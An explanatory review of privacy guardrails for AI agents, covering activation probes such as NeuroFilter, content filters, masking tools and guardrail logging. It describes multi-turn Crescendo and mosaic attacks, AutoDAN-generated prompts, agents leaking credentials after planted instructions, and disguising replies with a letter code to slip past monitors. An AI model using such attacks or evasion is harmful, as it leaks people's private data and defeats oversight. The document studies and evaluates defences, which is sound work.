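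PrivacyChecker's optional guideline is a written privacy policy that leaves out who receives the information. Under it, the model must avoid all references to medical conditions, omit precise dates, times and places, and treat any doubtful detail as sensitive. An agent that followed it literally could not book an appointment. The guideline is in effect a content policy for personal information, and it has the same faults as a strict Privacy category in Llama Guard. Adding it lowered GPT-4o's leakage only from 8.3% to 7.3% and made no difference to Qwen3-14B's. Wang and colleagues measured only leakage in that test, so the effect on helpfulness is unknown.

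A more useful rule would name the people and the occasion, such as "the agent may tell the patient's clinic what medication she takes, for appointments she has made." Applying it requires checking that the message is going to the clinic's real address and that the appointment is in her calendar. Ordinary code can check both, so the judge model only has to determine whether the draft contains more than her medication.

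## Using a model's internal activations to detect privacy attacks

Asking a second language model to judge each disclosure makes an agent slower and more expensive to run. NeuroFilter, which Das and Fioretto published in January 2026, instead uses activations that the agent's own model has already computed while processing a message to estimate whether the sender is seeking information they should not have. If the estimate is high enough, the software stops the agent before it writes a reply. The paper also tests Llama Guard 4, a content-safety filter, on the same attacks, which allows a direct comparison with guardrails built for privacy.

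### How a linear probe scores a message

A language model processes text in layers, and each layer represents every token as a long list of numbers, its activations. NeuroFilter normally uses the list for the last token of the message, because by then the model has processed its instructions, the patient's records and the whole message. A linear probe multiplies each number in the list by a weight and adds the results:

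*s* = *a*₁*w*₁ + *a*₂*w*₂ + … + *a*ₙ*w*ₙ.

Here *a*₁ to *a*ₙ are the activations, *w*₁ to *w*ₙ are the weights and *s* is the score. The software flags the message if *s* reaches a threshold *τ*.

Real lists have thousands of numbers, but the method works the same way with two. Suppose the weights are 1.5 and −1.0, and the threshold is 1.

| Message from an insurance agent | Activations | Score | Result |
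|---|---|---|---|
| Asks for the date of a hospital visit | (0.6, 1.2) | 0.6 × 1.5 − 1.2 × 1.0 = −0.3 | Allowed |
| Asks about an old illness unrelated to the claim | (2.0, 0.5) | 2.0 × 1.5 − 0.5 × 1.0 = 2.5 | Flagged |

If each message were a point on a sheet of paper, the threshold would be a straight line, and the method would flag the messages on one side of it. The method can work only if most attacks already fall on one side of such a line in the model's activations.

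To find the weights, Das and Fioretto run labelled prompts through the model, store the activations and fit a logistic regression. This turns each score into a probability that the prompt is an attack,

*p* = 1 / (1 + e^−(*s* + *b*)),

where *b* is a constant learned along with the weights. The penalty is −ln *p* for a prompt that is an attack and −ln(1 − *p*) for one that is not. If *b* is −1, the second message in the table has a probability of 0.82. Its penalty is 0.20 if it really is an attack and 1.70 if it is legitimate. Training changes the weights until the total penalty over all the examples is as small as possible. There is one probe for each layer, and the developer keeps the layer that works best.

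The labels come from ψ, the rule that specifies which attributes each role may receive. A prompt counts as an attack if it seeks an attribute for which ψ is 0, whether or not the agent would have revealed it. An honest insurance agent who asks for such an attribute therefore gets the same label as a fraudster. The method also assumes that the agent knows or can infer the sender's role. Someone who convincingly poses as the patient's doctor would be held to the doctor's rule, so the probe does not solve the problem of recipients who lie about their role.

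### Activation velocity

In the January version, probes trained on single prompts failed when Das and Fioretto applied them directly to attacks spread over a conversation. Each message in such an attack may be harmless by itself, so they looked at how the activations change between turns. They call this change activation velocity:

*v*(*t*) = *a*(*t*) − *a*(*t* − 1),

where *a*(*t*) is the list of activations after turn *t*, with the conversation so far included. A probe trained on these changes scores each one, and the software keeps a running sum:

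*C*(*t*) = *v*(1)·*w* + *v*(2)·*w* + … + *v*(*t*)·*w*.

The dot means multiplying matching numbers and adding the products, as in the first formula. Suppose a conversation starts at (0, 0), the weights are 1 and −1, and the threshold is 1.5.

| Turn | Activations | Change since the last turn | Score of the change | Running sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (0.4, 0.2) | (0.4, 0.2) | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| 2 | (0.9, 0.1) | (0.5, −0.1) | 0.6 | 0.8 |
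| 3 | (1.6, −0.2) | (0.7, −0.3) | 1.0 | 1.8 |

No single change reaches 1.5, but the sum does at turn 3, and the software stops the agent there.

The intermediate activations cancel in the sum, so *C*(3) is the difference between the latest activations and the starting ones, multiplied by the weights: 1.6 × 1 + (−0.2) × (−1) = 1.8. Two conversations with the same starting and latest activations therefore get the same score, even if their intermediate activations differ. The score can fall again if the conversation returns to harmless topics, so the software has to act as soon as the score crosses the threshold.

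Velocity therefore matters mainly in training. Das and Fioretto acknowledge that the sum measures total displacement, but argue that training on the separate steps teaches the probe the direction of an attack rather than how far one particular attacker moved. In their comparison, the velocity probe performed similarly to one trained on total displacement. The velocity probe caught every attack of an unfamiliar type but raised one false alarm, while the displacement probe raised no false alarms but missed two of the unfamiliar attacks. Das and Fioretto call this result preliminary.

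### The insurance experiment

The main test uses CMPL, a benchmark from an earlier paper by the same researchers and a colleague. An agent with a patient's records talks to an insurance agent about a claim for a recent hospital visit. The first agent may share only the patient's name, age, gender, policy details, latest visit, billing information and current conditions. Under this rule, the agent could disclose a patient's cancer while discussing a broken wrist, because cancer under treatment is a current condition. The probe learns whatever rule the developer writes, so it would learn this flaw too.

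For single-message attacks, Das and Fioretto used AutoDAN, a program that repeatedly varies simple attack prompts and keeps the more promising versions. They rewrote the legitimate prompts with the same program so that the probe could not tell them from attacks by style alone. For longer attacks, GPT-4o mini wrote the insurance agent's side of 20-turn conversations.

NeuroFilter was compared with three other guardrails. One was Llama Guard 4, which received the privacy rule and the agent's safety instructions as context. Another was the system of firewalls from Abdelnabi and colleagues, which restricts incoming messages and makes the data the agent receives less specific. Its rules were new ones derived from earlier CMPL conversations. The third, like NeuroFilter, used a direction in the model's activations, but found it with a sparse autoencoder, a network that breaks activations down into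 many features, only a few of which are active at a time.

| Test | Guardrail | Attacks missed | Effect on legitimate use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single message, Qwen 2.5 7B | Sparse autoencoder | 0% | About 0.5% of prompts flagged |
| Single message, Qwen 2.5 7B | Llama Guard 4 | 100% | None flagged |
| Single message, Qwen 2.5 7B | NeuroFilter | 0% | None flagged |
| Conversation, Qwen 2.5 32B | Firewalls | 2.5% | No tasks completed |
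| Conversation, Qwen 2.5 32B | Llama Guard 4 | 100% | None flagged |
| Conversation, Qwen 2.5 32B | NeuroFilter | 0% | About 5% of conversations flagged |

The paper lists the two small false-positive rates as 0.0054 and 0.05 in a column of percentages, but the test sets are too small for either percentage to be possible. Both values make sense as fractions. A rate of 0.05 would be one false alarm in 20 legitimate conversations, and the appendix reports one false alarm for this model, at turn 3. Das and Fioretto nevertheless write that the probe fully preserved legitimate use.

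Llama Guard labelled every prompt and every conversation "safe", so its lack of false alarms doesn't show that it can distinguish privacy attacks from ordinary requests. The result is consistent with the filter's focus on dangerous content, since a polite question about somebody's medical history contains none. The test may still understate what Llama Guard could do. Meta trained it to apply the rules in its category list, so a developer might get better results by rewriting the Privacy category for this task than by adding the rule as context.

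The firewalls stopped nearly every attack, but they also removed every detail the insurance agent needed, and the share of legitimate tasks completed fell from 100% to zero. Task completion had not collapsed in Abdelnabi and colleagues' own travel tests, but Das and Fioretto adapted the system to a new task and ran it with Qwen 2.5 32B, a much weaker model than those tests used. Rules that block a policy number during an insurance claim are plainly wrong, and a human reviewer would probably have noticed them. The comparison shows that automatically written rules can fail badly, a conclusion Das and Fioretto state cautiously, but it is weak evidence against firewalls in general.

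The timing of the probe's flags matters as well as their number. In the revised tests, the probe flagged every attack of the original type within three turns. Das and Fioretto had reported in January that the earliest leaks came at turn 4 in the insurance conversations and turn 15 in a scheduling task, so flags that early should usually prevent a disclosure. Results for legitimate users varied more between models. With GPT-OSS 20B, an open model from OpenAI, the probe flagged 25% of legitimate conversations at turn 2. The insurance agents in those conversations would have received a refusal at that point, even if the flag disappeared later.

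### What the check costs

The table gives the costs per turn that Das and Fioretto report for the conversation test.

| | Llama Guard 4 | Firewalls | NeuroFilter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic operations | 2.67 trillion | 93.75 trillion | 10,240 |
| Operations relative to NeuroFilter | 261 million | 9.16 billion | 1 |
| Delay | 0.52 seconds | 2 to 5 seconds | 3.22 nanoseconds |

These figures are so far apart because they cover different things. NeuroFilter's 10,240 operations are one multiplication and one addition for each of 5,120 activations. Computing the activations takes far more work, which the table leaves out because the agent's model must do it anyway to answer the message. Leaving it out is fair for legitimate messages. But if the probe blocks a message, the agent's model has already processed it, whereas a separate filter could have stopped it before a large model started on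 it.

The exact delay is doubtful too. The paper gives about 0.1 microseconds for the smaller Qwen model, roughly 30 times the delay for the larger model, even though the smaller one has fewer activations and so needs less arithmetic. The two figures probably come from different methods, but either delay is far too short for a user to notice.

Training NeuroFilter also takes little compute. According to the paper's table, training the firewalls takes about 270,000 times as much. The text gives the ratio as 4.08 million, but that figure is for the sparse autoencoder. NeuroFilter's figure covers only fitting the weights to stored activations. A developer would also have to write or generate the example attacks and run them all through the model, which would probably take most of the effort.

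### Can a probe for harmful requests detect privacy attacks?

Das and Fioretto tested whether a probe trained on harmful requests also detects privacy attacks, as it should if they were simply another kind of harmful request. They trained the probe on 2,000 attacks and 2,000 harmless prompts from WildJailbreak, a public dataset of attempts to get forbidden content, and applied it to the single-message insurance prompts. With GPT-OSS 20B, its accuracy was close to 50% on several layers, no better than guessing, and never exceeded 65%. The paper's January version had reported accuracy of up to 85%, except on one early layer, where it was higher. In both versions the probe was far less accurate than one trained on privacy attacks, but the size of the gap depended on details of the test.

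This failure may occur because privacy attacks look different from harmful requests inside the model, as Das and Fioretto argue, or because harmfulness probes do badly on any unfamiliar data. In *False Sense of Security*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025) found strong evidence for the second explanation. Their probes were more than 98% accurate on new prompts from the datasets used in training, but often failed on harmful prompts from other datasets. One probe on Llama 3.1 70B scored 99.4% on familiar data but detected only 0.5% of the harmful requests in HarmBench, another standard dataset.

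A fairer test would apply the same probe to unfamiliar harmful requests and to privacy attacks, and compare the two scores. Developers can't count on a harmfulness probe to protect privacy, but until someone runs this test, it's unclear whether the probe misses privacy attacks because they involve privacy or because it does poorly on any unfamiliar request.

The other finding concerns two privacy tasks. Besides the insurance scenario, CMPL has one in which an agent arranges a job interview and may reveal when its user is free, but not the other entries in the calendar. Das and Fioretto compared the weights of the two probes using cosine similarity, which is 1 for lists of numbers that point the same way and 0 for lists at right angles:

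cos *θ* = (*u*·*w*) / (|*u*| × |*w*|).

For example, the weights (1.5, −1.0) and (1.0, 1.5) have a similarity of zero, because 1.5 × 1.0 − 1.0 × 1.5 = 0. Moving a message's activations along one direction doesn't change its score on the other. Across the layers of Qwen 2.5 32B, the average similarity was 0 in the revision and 0.16 in January. Das and Fioretto conclude that there is no universal direction for privacy violations and that each setting needs its own probe.

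This fits contextual integrity well, but a low cosine similarity is weaker evidence than it seems. Two random directions in a 5,120-dimensional space are almost always close to perpendicular, with a cosine similarity typically about 0.01 above or below zero. Two probes for the same task could also have quite different weights if they were trained on different examples. Training two probes on separate halves of the insurance data would show how much similarity to expect when the task is the same. Applying the scheduling probe to insurance attacks would be a more direct test.

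If each setting needs its own probe, a hospital with dozens of tasks would need dozens of probes. Das and Fioretto suggest a way to reduce this work. They trained a probe for each forbidden attribute, using prompts that asked for it and prompts that did not, then combined the probes into one. On the insurance task, the combined probe was more than 90% accurate in most of the later layers. A hospital might therefore keep a library of probes, such as one for family history and one for past illnesses, and combine those for the attributes that each task forbids.

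### What the perfect scores may measure

That combined probe, which adds together probes for forbidden topics, works nearly as well as a probe for "privacy-violating intent", so NeuroFilter may mostly be detecting that a message asks about a forbidden topic. Detecting topics would be enough for a perfect score in the insurance scenario, because every conversation is with an insurance agent and the rule reduces to a fixed list of things the agent may and may not discuss.

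The insurance test doesn't include a doctor who asks the same questions and should get answers. A probe that flagged every mention of past illnesses would pass the test and then block the doctor. Testing for this would require pairs of identical questions from people with different roles, where the probe should allow one and flag the other.

The size of the single-message test is also misleading, because its 16,000 examples come from only 40 attack prompts and 40 legitimate ones, each paired with 200 invented patient profiles. Das and Fioretto trained on 70% of the pairs and put no pair in both the training and test sets, but they do not appear to have separated the prompts. With 200 copies of each prompt, nearly every prompt in the test set would also have been in the training set with a different patient. The probe could then succeed by recognising the 40 attacks from the training set.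 Splitting the data by prompt, or by forbidden attribute, would show whether it can recognise new ones.

Other probes have learned shortcuts of this kind. Wang, Wei and colleagues showed that a simple classifier that counts words and short phrases was usually more than 95% accurate on the same data as their probes. When they replaced the dangerous content of harmful requests with something innocent but kept the sentence structure, the probes still flagged most of them. The probes also flagged between 40% and 80% of harmless questions that contained alarming words, such as how to "kill" a computer process.

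NeuroFilter's legitimate prompts match the attacks in style, which should prevent some of these shortcuts. But the vocabulary still differs, because the legitimate prompts are about permitted attributes and the attacks are about forbidden ones. Running a word-counting classifier on the same prompts would be an easy way to check how much the activations add to detection.

The conversation test, by contrast, is small. The rates in the revision are consistent with 40 attacks and 40 legitimate conversations, half of each used for testing, but the stated total of 800 turns would fit only half as many conversations. If the probe faced 20 attacks and missed none, its true miss rate could still be as high as about 14% at the usual 95% confidence level. The false-positive rate is equally uncertain and matters more in practice, because most conversations are legitimate. If attacks are rare, a false-positive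 rate of 5% would make most of the probe's flags false alarms.

### Unfamiliar attackers and divided questions

Das and Fioretto tested their conversation probes, which had learned only from CMPL conversations, on Crescendo attacks, in which the attacker begins with harmless questions and escalates gradually. GPT-4o mini carried out these attacks live against the agents. With the thresholds chosen in training, the probe for GPT-OSS 20B had still missed 55% of the attacks after 20 turns, the worst result among the three models. With the threshold set to zero, the probes flagged every attack within 10 turns, and false alarms increased only slightly.

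Das and Fioretto recommend a threshold of zero as the more general choice. This is plausible because a threshold tuned on one attacker's conversations may be too high for a slower attacker. But they compared the two thresholds on the same Crescendo attacks, so zero should still be tested on attacks that weren't used to choose it. A flag at turn 10 may also come too late, because some insurance conversations in the January tests leaked at turn 4.

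Mosaic attacks, which divide a forbidden question into harmless-looking parts, were harder to detect. This test used 450 attacks and 450 harmless conversations from Fractured SORRY-Bench, a dataset about harmful content such as hate speech and criminal advice. The probes' accuracy exceeded 80% after three turns and peaked above 90%. Averaged over all turns, it was between 87% and 89%, depending on the model. Das and Fioretto think that one direction cannot represent such varied harms well, and suggest training a separate probe for each. The result shows that activation velocity can also help a content-safety filter, but the test did not measure how well the method detects mosaic attacks on private data such as medical records.

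Research on other detectors supports the general idea of judging a whole conversation. *Jailbreak Detection on Large Language Models via Contrastive Prototype Structures* (2026) tested a detector named JDPI on conversations meant to elicit harmful content, and counted a conversation as flagged if JDPI flagged any turn.

| Input to JDPI | Attacks missed | Harmless conversations flagged |
|---|---|---|
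| Each message separately | 6.3% | 51.2% |
| Each message with the user's earlier messages | 4.2% | 22.0% |

Adding the history reduced both kinds of error, although JDPI still stopped more than a fifth of harmless conversations. In the same test, a simpler classifier caught every attack only because it flagged every conversation, so a low bypass rate means little without the false-positive rate.

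### Evidence from other research groups

No independent group seems to have repeated the NeuroFilter experiments. In *Do LLMs Know What Is Private Internally?*, Wang, Xiong and Shu (2026) ran the closest test of the underlying idea. They wrote 500 pairs of situations that involve the same fact about the same person but differ in the recipient and the reason for sharing. In one pair, a doctor discusses a patient's depression either with a consulting specialist or with friends at a dinner party. Their test is much closer to contextual integrity than the insurance test, because a probe cannot succeed by recognising the medical condition.

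Linear probes separated the appropriate and inappropriate versions almost perfectly in all four models tested. The researchers then applied a probe trained on these pairs to ConfAIde's second tier, which uses situations written by other people. Its best AUROC was 0.84, where AUROC is the chance that the probe ranks a randomly chosen appropriate case above a randomly chosen inappropriate one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The probe therefore still worked on new situations, but much less well than on its own data. NeuroFilter's performance might drop by a similar amount on real requests.

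The study also claims that models do not represent privacy as a single direction, but its results leave open the possibility that a well-trained single direction works. The researchers used principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which the data vary most. On ConfAIde, one direction gave an AUROC of only 0.43 and three gave 0.77, which shows that the direction of greatest variation is a poor guide to privacy. However, their linear probe, which also uses just one direction, did best of all.

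These probes were applied to descriptions of a situation followed by a request to judge it, which is an easier task than detecting a disguised attack. The models also often failed to use the distinction in their responses. On ConfAIde's third tier, where someone asks a confidant for a secret, they leaked the secret in 23.7% to 38.5% of scenarios. The probes suggest that the activations contain the relevant information even when a model leaks the secret.

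Wang, Xiong and Shu therefore tried changing the activations instead of only reading them, which is called steering. They found separate directions for the type of information, the recipient and the transmission principle, and added all three to the model's activations as it wrote. The table compares the share of third-tier scenarios with a leak under this method and under one general privacy direction added at the same strength.

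| Model | No steering | One direction | Three directions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 24.1% | 21.9% | 0.0% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 38.5% | 39.3% | 15.2% |
| Mistral 7B | 25.9% | 54.6% | 1.9% |
| Llama 2 7B | 23.7% | 76.7% | 43.3% |

Steering along all three directions together greatly reduced leakage in three models but nearly doubled it in Llama 2. At half the strength, steering along any one of them alone more than doubled Llama 3.1's leakage. Almost all of these scenarios require keeping the secret, so a model that could no longer share anything would also show 0% leakage. The researchers acknowledge that steering along three directions can worsen a model's answers in general. For now, a probe that only reads activations is safer to deploy, because its mistakes do not change how the model answers other messages.

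*TrajGuard* (2026) tracks activations while the model writes its reply, because the end of the user's message may not be the best place to look. In attacks that sought harmful content, activations at the end of the prompt often looked like those of harmless prompts and moved towards a harmful region only as the reply progressed. This shift came almost at once in Vicuna 7B but took more than 37 steps in Llama 2 7B. If well-disguised privacy attacks behave the same way, NeuroFilter would miss some that a probe running during the reply could catch, though by then the agent may have begun to disclose information.

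*Caught in the Act(ivation)* also applies this approach to credentials, such as passwords, with a system that monitors activations to stop agents from leaking them after reading planted instructions. The system checks the activations at the positions of the credentials before the model writes anything, so an attacker gains nothing by having the agent encode its output. Das and Fioretto tested a similar evasion by adding an instruction to disguise the reply with a simple letter code. Their probe examines the request, not the reply, so it still detected the attacks, though with slightly less confidence.

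### Where such a probe can be used

A developer needs access to a model's activations to run a probe on it. Developers can get this access with open models, and companies have it when they run their own models. A clinic that uses a commercial model through the provider's servers would normally receive only text, so the provider would have to train and run the probe. Anthropic can use a probe in Constitutional Classifiers++ because it runs the Claude models itself. A provider serving thousands of clinics would need each clinic's privacy rules, or at least examples of what each one forbids.

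Probes also need maintenance. Das and Fioretto trained probes on the base version of Qwen 2.5 7B and applied them to the instruction-tuned version. Probes on some later layers still worked well, but most became less accurate, so Das and Fioretto recommend retraining after every round of fine-tuning. Running the model at lower numerical precision, as developers often do to save memory, made little difference. A change in the privacy rule may also require retraining, because the probe learned the old rule from its examples. Nobody can tell which rule a probe represents by inspecting its 5,120 weights, whereas a firewall's written rules are easy to read and correct.

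NeuroFilter's greatest limitation is that it detects requests for forbidden information, but many disclosures involve no such request. In AgentCIScope, agents leaked information while carrying out their own users' instructions. Matt Robb's buyer asked to collect a keyboard, as any honest buyer would. A probe trained to recognise attacks would have flagged nothing in the buyer's messages, and Muse would still have sent the address.

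## Running both kinds of guardrail in one agent

No single guardrail stops every disclosure, so an agent that handles private data needs several. How well they work depends on where each one runs, what it does when it detects a problem, and what data it keeps afterwards.

### One email about sick leave

Suppose the cancer patient tells her agent, "Email my manager that I'm off sick next week. The dates are in the clinic's letter." The letter also contains her diagnosis, her medication and her sister's phone number as an emergency contact. She wants her manager to know only the dates she will be away and that the reason is medical.

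| Point | Content-safety filter | Privacy guardrail | Information the privacy guardrail needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Her request | Finds nothing harmful | Lets it through | That the request comes from the account's owner |
| The clinic's letter | Looks for planted instructions | Passes on the dates and withholds the rest | What the task requires |
| The draft email | Finds nothing harmful | Removes or rewrites private details | Who will read it, and what she wants that person to know |
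| The tool call that sends it | Finds nothing harmful | Checks the address and the data's permitted readers | Her manager's verified address |
| Memory | Finds nothing harmful | Saves the manager's address but not the reason for her absence | Who can read the memory, and for how long |
| Log | Records its verdicts | Records what kind of detail it removed | Why the log exists and who reads it |

Each privacy guardrail can catch a mistake made at an earlier point. If the diagnosis gets past the check on the letter, a judge such as PrivacyChecker may still remove it from the draft. The comparison with information-flow labels should come last, so that nothing can change the text or the recipient afterwards. If a masking tool such as Privacy Filter replaced names before the text went to an outside model, the software has to restore them before this last check. Otherwise the check would approve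 placeholders, and the real values would go out unchecked.

The content-safety filter matters little in this example, but it would matter if the patient added that some days she no longer wanted to be alive. The filter should then detect a risk of self-harm, and the agent should offer her support. The privacy guardrail should keep the same sentence out of the email to control who else reads it. Blocking the whole request would serve neither purpose, and her manager would still not know that she was ill.

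### Routes out of the agent

Commercial products cover only some of these points. Cloudera's *Guardrails in Agent Studio* lists four places where a guardrail can run (before text reaches the model, after the model answers, before a tool runs and after the tool returns data), but does not include memory or logs.

AWS's *AGENTSEC08-BP02 Output filtering for sensitive information* warns developers against filtering only the replies that users see. It recommends applying the same filter to memory, logs and messages sent to other agents, because an attacker may target any of them. This takes care even with AWS's own memory service, which removes personal identifiers from long-term memories by default but keeps the original text in short-term memory.

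Amazon's filter for personal identifiers has a larger gap. It skips anything the model writes into a tool call and anything a tool returns, according to AWS's *Remove PII from conversations by using sensitive information filters*. In the sick-leave example, the clinic's letter arrives as a tool result, and the email goes out in a tool call. If the developer only switched the filter on, it would check the patient's request and the agent's closing remark ("I've emailed your manager"), but not the letter or the email. To cover them, the developer would have to extract their text and submit it to the filter separately.

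### Six responses to a detection

Suppose the draft reads, "I'm having chemotherapy for breast cancer on Tuesday and will be back the following Monday." The agent could respond in six ways.

| Response | What the manager receives | Drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Refuse | Nothing | Her absence goes unexplained |
| Mask | "I'm having TREATMENT for MEDICAL_CONDITION on Tuesday and will be back the following Monday." | It reveals that she is hiding a condition |
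| Coarsen | "I'm off sick next week and will be back the following Monday." | The manager may need more detail |
| Leave out | "I'll be away next week and back the following Monday." | The manager may record it as holiday |
| Ask the user | Nothing until she answers | Frequent questions become tiring |
| Send to a human reviewer | Nothing until the reviewer decides | The reviewer learns her diagnosis |

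Coarsening works best here because the manager needs to know that this is sick leave. Leaving a detail out is better when the recipient has no use for it, as with her sister's phone number. Masking suits a log or a training set, but in a letter, placeholders look strange and draw attention to what is missing.

Agents usually refuse to produce harmful content because the harmful part is normally what the user asked for. Removing the dangerous steps from weapon instructions, for example, leaves little to answer with. But the diagnosis in the patient's email is incidental, and the agent can do everything she asked without it. Refusal is also the right response to a privacy risk when the private fact is the entire request, as when a user asks for a stranger's address.

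Built-in settings often omit the more useful responses, such as making a detail less specific or asking the user. Cloudera's guardrails either block a request or mask part of it. Amazon's filter can do either, or report what it found without acting. AWS recommends masking for most sensitive data and blocking for passwords and private keys. A developer who wants the other responses can start from Amazon's report-only setting but has to build the rest.

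Human review is also a less suitable fallback for privacy than for content safety. A reviewer may need to read a possible threat to protect someone, but reviewing a possible leak exposes the information to one more person. When the agent is unsure whether to disclose something, the best person to ask is usually the user, who already knows the information and whose wishes may settle the matter.

### OneShield

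IBM's OneShield separates detecting a problem from deciding what to do about it (DeLuca, Zhang and colleagues, 2025). Its small detectors run in parallel, and none receives the others' results. Some classify text, for example as hateful or as health advice. Others extract personal identifiers or compare the text with confidential documents. A policy manager then collects all the findings and allows, blocks or masks the text.

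Combining the results of both guardrails lets a single rule depend on both. A company might allow people's names and tolerate mildly rude language, but block any sentence that combines a name with hate speech. A content-safety filter and a masking tool that worked separately could not apply this rule, because the filter would detect only the hate speech and the masking tool only the name.

The policy manager receives the text and the findings, but DeLuca and colleagues do not list the recipient among its inputs. It would therefore treat the patient's diagnosis the same way in an email to her doctor as in one to her manager, unless a developer selected a different policy for each. This design could account for the recipient more easily than a single classifier could, because the detectors would not need retraining.

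OneShield also shows how human review can work. InstructLab, an open-source project from IBM and Red Hat, lets anyone propose training material for language models. OneShield checked more than 1,200 proposals, flagged those that might violate the project's code of conduct, and held them for review by a team of about ten people. The team confirmed violations in 8.25% of all proposals, or about 100. DeLuca and colleagues don't report how many flagged proposals the team cleared or how many violations OneShield missed.

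One detector's results suggest that the reviewers were necessary. On text from InstructLab, the self-harm detector found every real case and wrongly flagged at most 0.32% of harmless passages. Real cases were so rare that roughly two thirds of its flags were false alarms. The percentages are consistent with as few as 17 real cases, so the perfect recall is weak evidence. The contributions were meant for publication, so it was easy to show them to ten people, which a clinic could not do with its patients' letters.

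### GLiNER Guard

Running a separate model for each job adds cost and delay. *GLiNER Guard* (Minko, Sadiekh and Kokuykin, 2026) combines both jobs in one small model. Like Opir, it checks a text against a list of labels in a single pass, and in the same pass it marks the position of any personal identifiers.

There are three versions. The standard compact model processes the text and the labels together. A second compact model processes the labels separately, so a company with a fixed policy can process them once and reuse the results. The third, Omni, is larger and adapts better to new labels. The table gives F1 scores as percentages. The safety score is an average over three public datasets, two of which have separate tests for prompts and responses. The other scores are for the complete system, which adds hand-written rules to the model.

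| Version | Parameters | Safety | Names | Addresses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compact | 147 million | 73.8 | 75.7 | 65.9 |
| Compact, reusable labels | 145 million | 74.3 | 69.5 | 68.7 |
| Omni | 209 million | 76.9 | 52.3 | 54.6 |

On safety, all three versions of GLiNER Guard beat Llama Guard 4, a 12-billion-parameter model that scored 69.7. The best model in the comparison, the 8-billion-parameter YuFeng-XGuard, scored 86.4. GLiNER Guard's main weakness was judging responses. On a multilingual dataset, its compact version scored 66.2 for prompts but only 48.5 for responses, while YuFeng-XGuard scored 85.8 for prompts and 79.2 for responses. This weakness matters for an agent because its own messages do much of the damage.

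Omni is the best version for safety but the worst for identifiers. It tends to mark a first name and a surname separately, and the software that joins such fragments handled its output badly. Without the added rules, the model scored 83.1 on names. The same software was essential for addresses, where no version scored above 6.6 without it. The compact model averaged 86.2 over all 13 types of identifier, but this is a poor measure of the model itself because rules alone detect 11 of them. These tests use synthetic Russian text that Minko and colleagues created. On English medical consultations from SPY, the compact model found 65.9% of names, compared with 80.4% for Presidio, and 89.1% of identity numbers, compared with 38.9% for Presidio.

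The speed gained by doing both jobs in one model is harder to establish than the model's scores. On one graphics processor, the compact model handled 193.6 requests a second, 58% more than GLiNER2, the general-purpose model whose design it adapts. But GLiNER2 can also do both jobs in one pass, so that gain doesn't come from combining them. Minko and colleagues did not time their model against a separate safety filter and masking tool, which is the comparison a developer would need. For single requests, the compact model took 0.020 seconds, against 0.744 for WildGuard and 0.051 for the more accurate YuFeng-XGuard.

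Another test sent only uncertain cases to the larger model, YuFeng-XGuard. The combined score was 81.1 when YuFeng-XGuard checked 62% of prompts and 77.4 when it checked 43%, compared with 85.8 for YuFeng-XGuard alone. A company using this approach would save about half of the larger model's work but lose several points of accuracy.

Even a perfect version of GLiNER Guard would have no information about what the patient's manager may know.

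### When masking hides what a safety filter needs

A guardrail for one purpose can weaken a guardrail for the other. For example, Amazon's filter can mask people's ages. If a child writes, "I'm 13 years old. How do I lose 10 kilos fast?", the age makes the question alarming. A safety filter that received the message with a placeholder for the age would have to judge it as if an adult might have written it. Replacing the age with an invented one could be worse, because it would give the filter false evidence.

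If the same company runs both guardrails, the simplest solution is to run the safety filter on the original text and mask the text afterwards. If the user's own device masks the text before sending it to a provider, the provider's filter never receives the age. The device could instead replace the age with a coarser fact, such as "under 18". Placeholders that show the type of identifier also preserve more information than deletion does. For example, a rule against hateful sentences about named people still works if PRIVATE_PERSON replaces the name, but not if the masking tool deletes it.

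Personal details can also mislead a safety filter. In *Clio*, Tamkin, McCain and colleagues (2024) found that Anthropic's safety classifiers often wrongly flagged requests for help with résumés and job applications. They suggest that the cause may be the personal information in these documents, which also often appears in attempts to track people. Masking these details before the filter runs might therefore prevent some false alarms but hide some real dangers. A developer could measure both effects by running the same labelled conversations through the filter with and without masking.

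### Guardrail logs and the GDPR

A guardrail that records every private detail it stops will build up a store of private details. In Amazon's products, for example, if a developer turns on logging of model requests, the log contains the original request even when the filter has masked it. The filter's detailed report also includes the original value of each identifier it found, so that other software can use those values. Amazon offers a separate tool for masking logs, but the developer has to set it up.

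The data-minimisation rule in Article 5 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) requires organisations to keep personal data "adequate, relevant and limited to what is necessary" for its purpose. Article 5 also forbids them to keep data in identifiable form for longer than that purpose requires, and Article 9 adds stricter conditions for health data. An organisation therefore has to decide what a guardrail log is for and be able to justify each field and how long it keeps the data. The GDPR does not ban these logs or set a fixed retention period for them.

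For the patient's email, two logs might look like this.

| Field | Full log | Reduced log |
|---|---|---|
| User | Her name and account | A random case number |
| Detected text | "chemotherapy for breast cancer" | Not stored |
| Type of information | Medical condition | Medical condition |
| Recipient | Her manager's name and address | Employer |
| Action | Coarsened | Coarsened |

The reduced log is enough to count how often agents try to tell employers about medical conditions. AWS recommends recording the same three things: the type of data, the action and the destination. It also recommends an alarm for sudden increases, which may mean an attacker is extracting data. A developer cannot tell from the reduced log whether a particular decision was right. To investigate errors, they could keep the full text of a small sample for a few days, in a separate store that few people can access.

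Even with the text removed, the log entry is still legally personal data if the company can connect the case number to the patient's account, and it reveals that she has a medical condition. DeLuca and colleagues write that developers can easily encode the GDPR's details in OneShield's policies. That is plausible for definitions, such as which identifiers count as personal data. But whether a log entry is necessary depends on its purpose, which a detector cannot determine from the text.

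### Monitoring for misuse with less exposure

Content-safety teams have a strong reason to keep more than minimal logs. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* explains that the most sophisticated misuse can involve many tasks spread over several sessions and accounts. A system that checks each exchange and immediately discards it cannot connect those tasks. It would also miss gradual privacy attacks, such as someone extracting a medical record one question at a time over a week.

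Starting with its Fable 5 model, Anthropic therefore keeps business customers' prompts and outputs for at least 30 days, then deletes them unless a safety investigation or the law requires otherwise. Many customers in regulated industries found this hard to accept. In September 2026, Anthropic announced an alternative that lets customers store the data in their own cloud accounts under their own encryption keys. Automated systems search a rolling window of traffic for signs of serious misuse and send any flags to the customer, without Anthropic's staff needing to read anything.

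This changes who holds the conversations, but not how much they keep. If a hospital used the system, its patients' letters would be stored in the hospital's own account, and the hospital would still have to justify keeping them. Sending flags to the customer works well when a thief has stolen an employee's password, but it may work less well when the customer is misusing the model.

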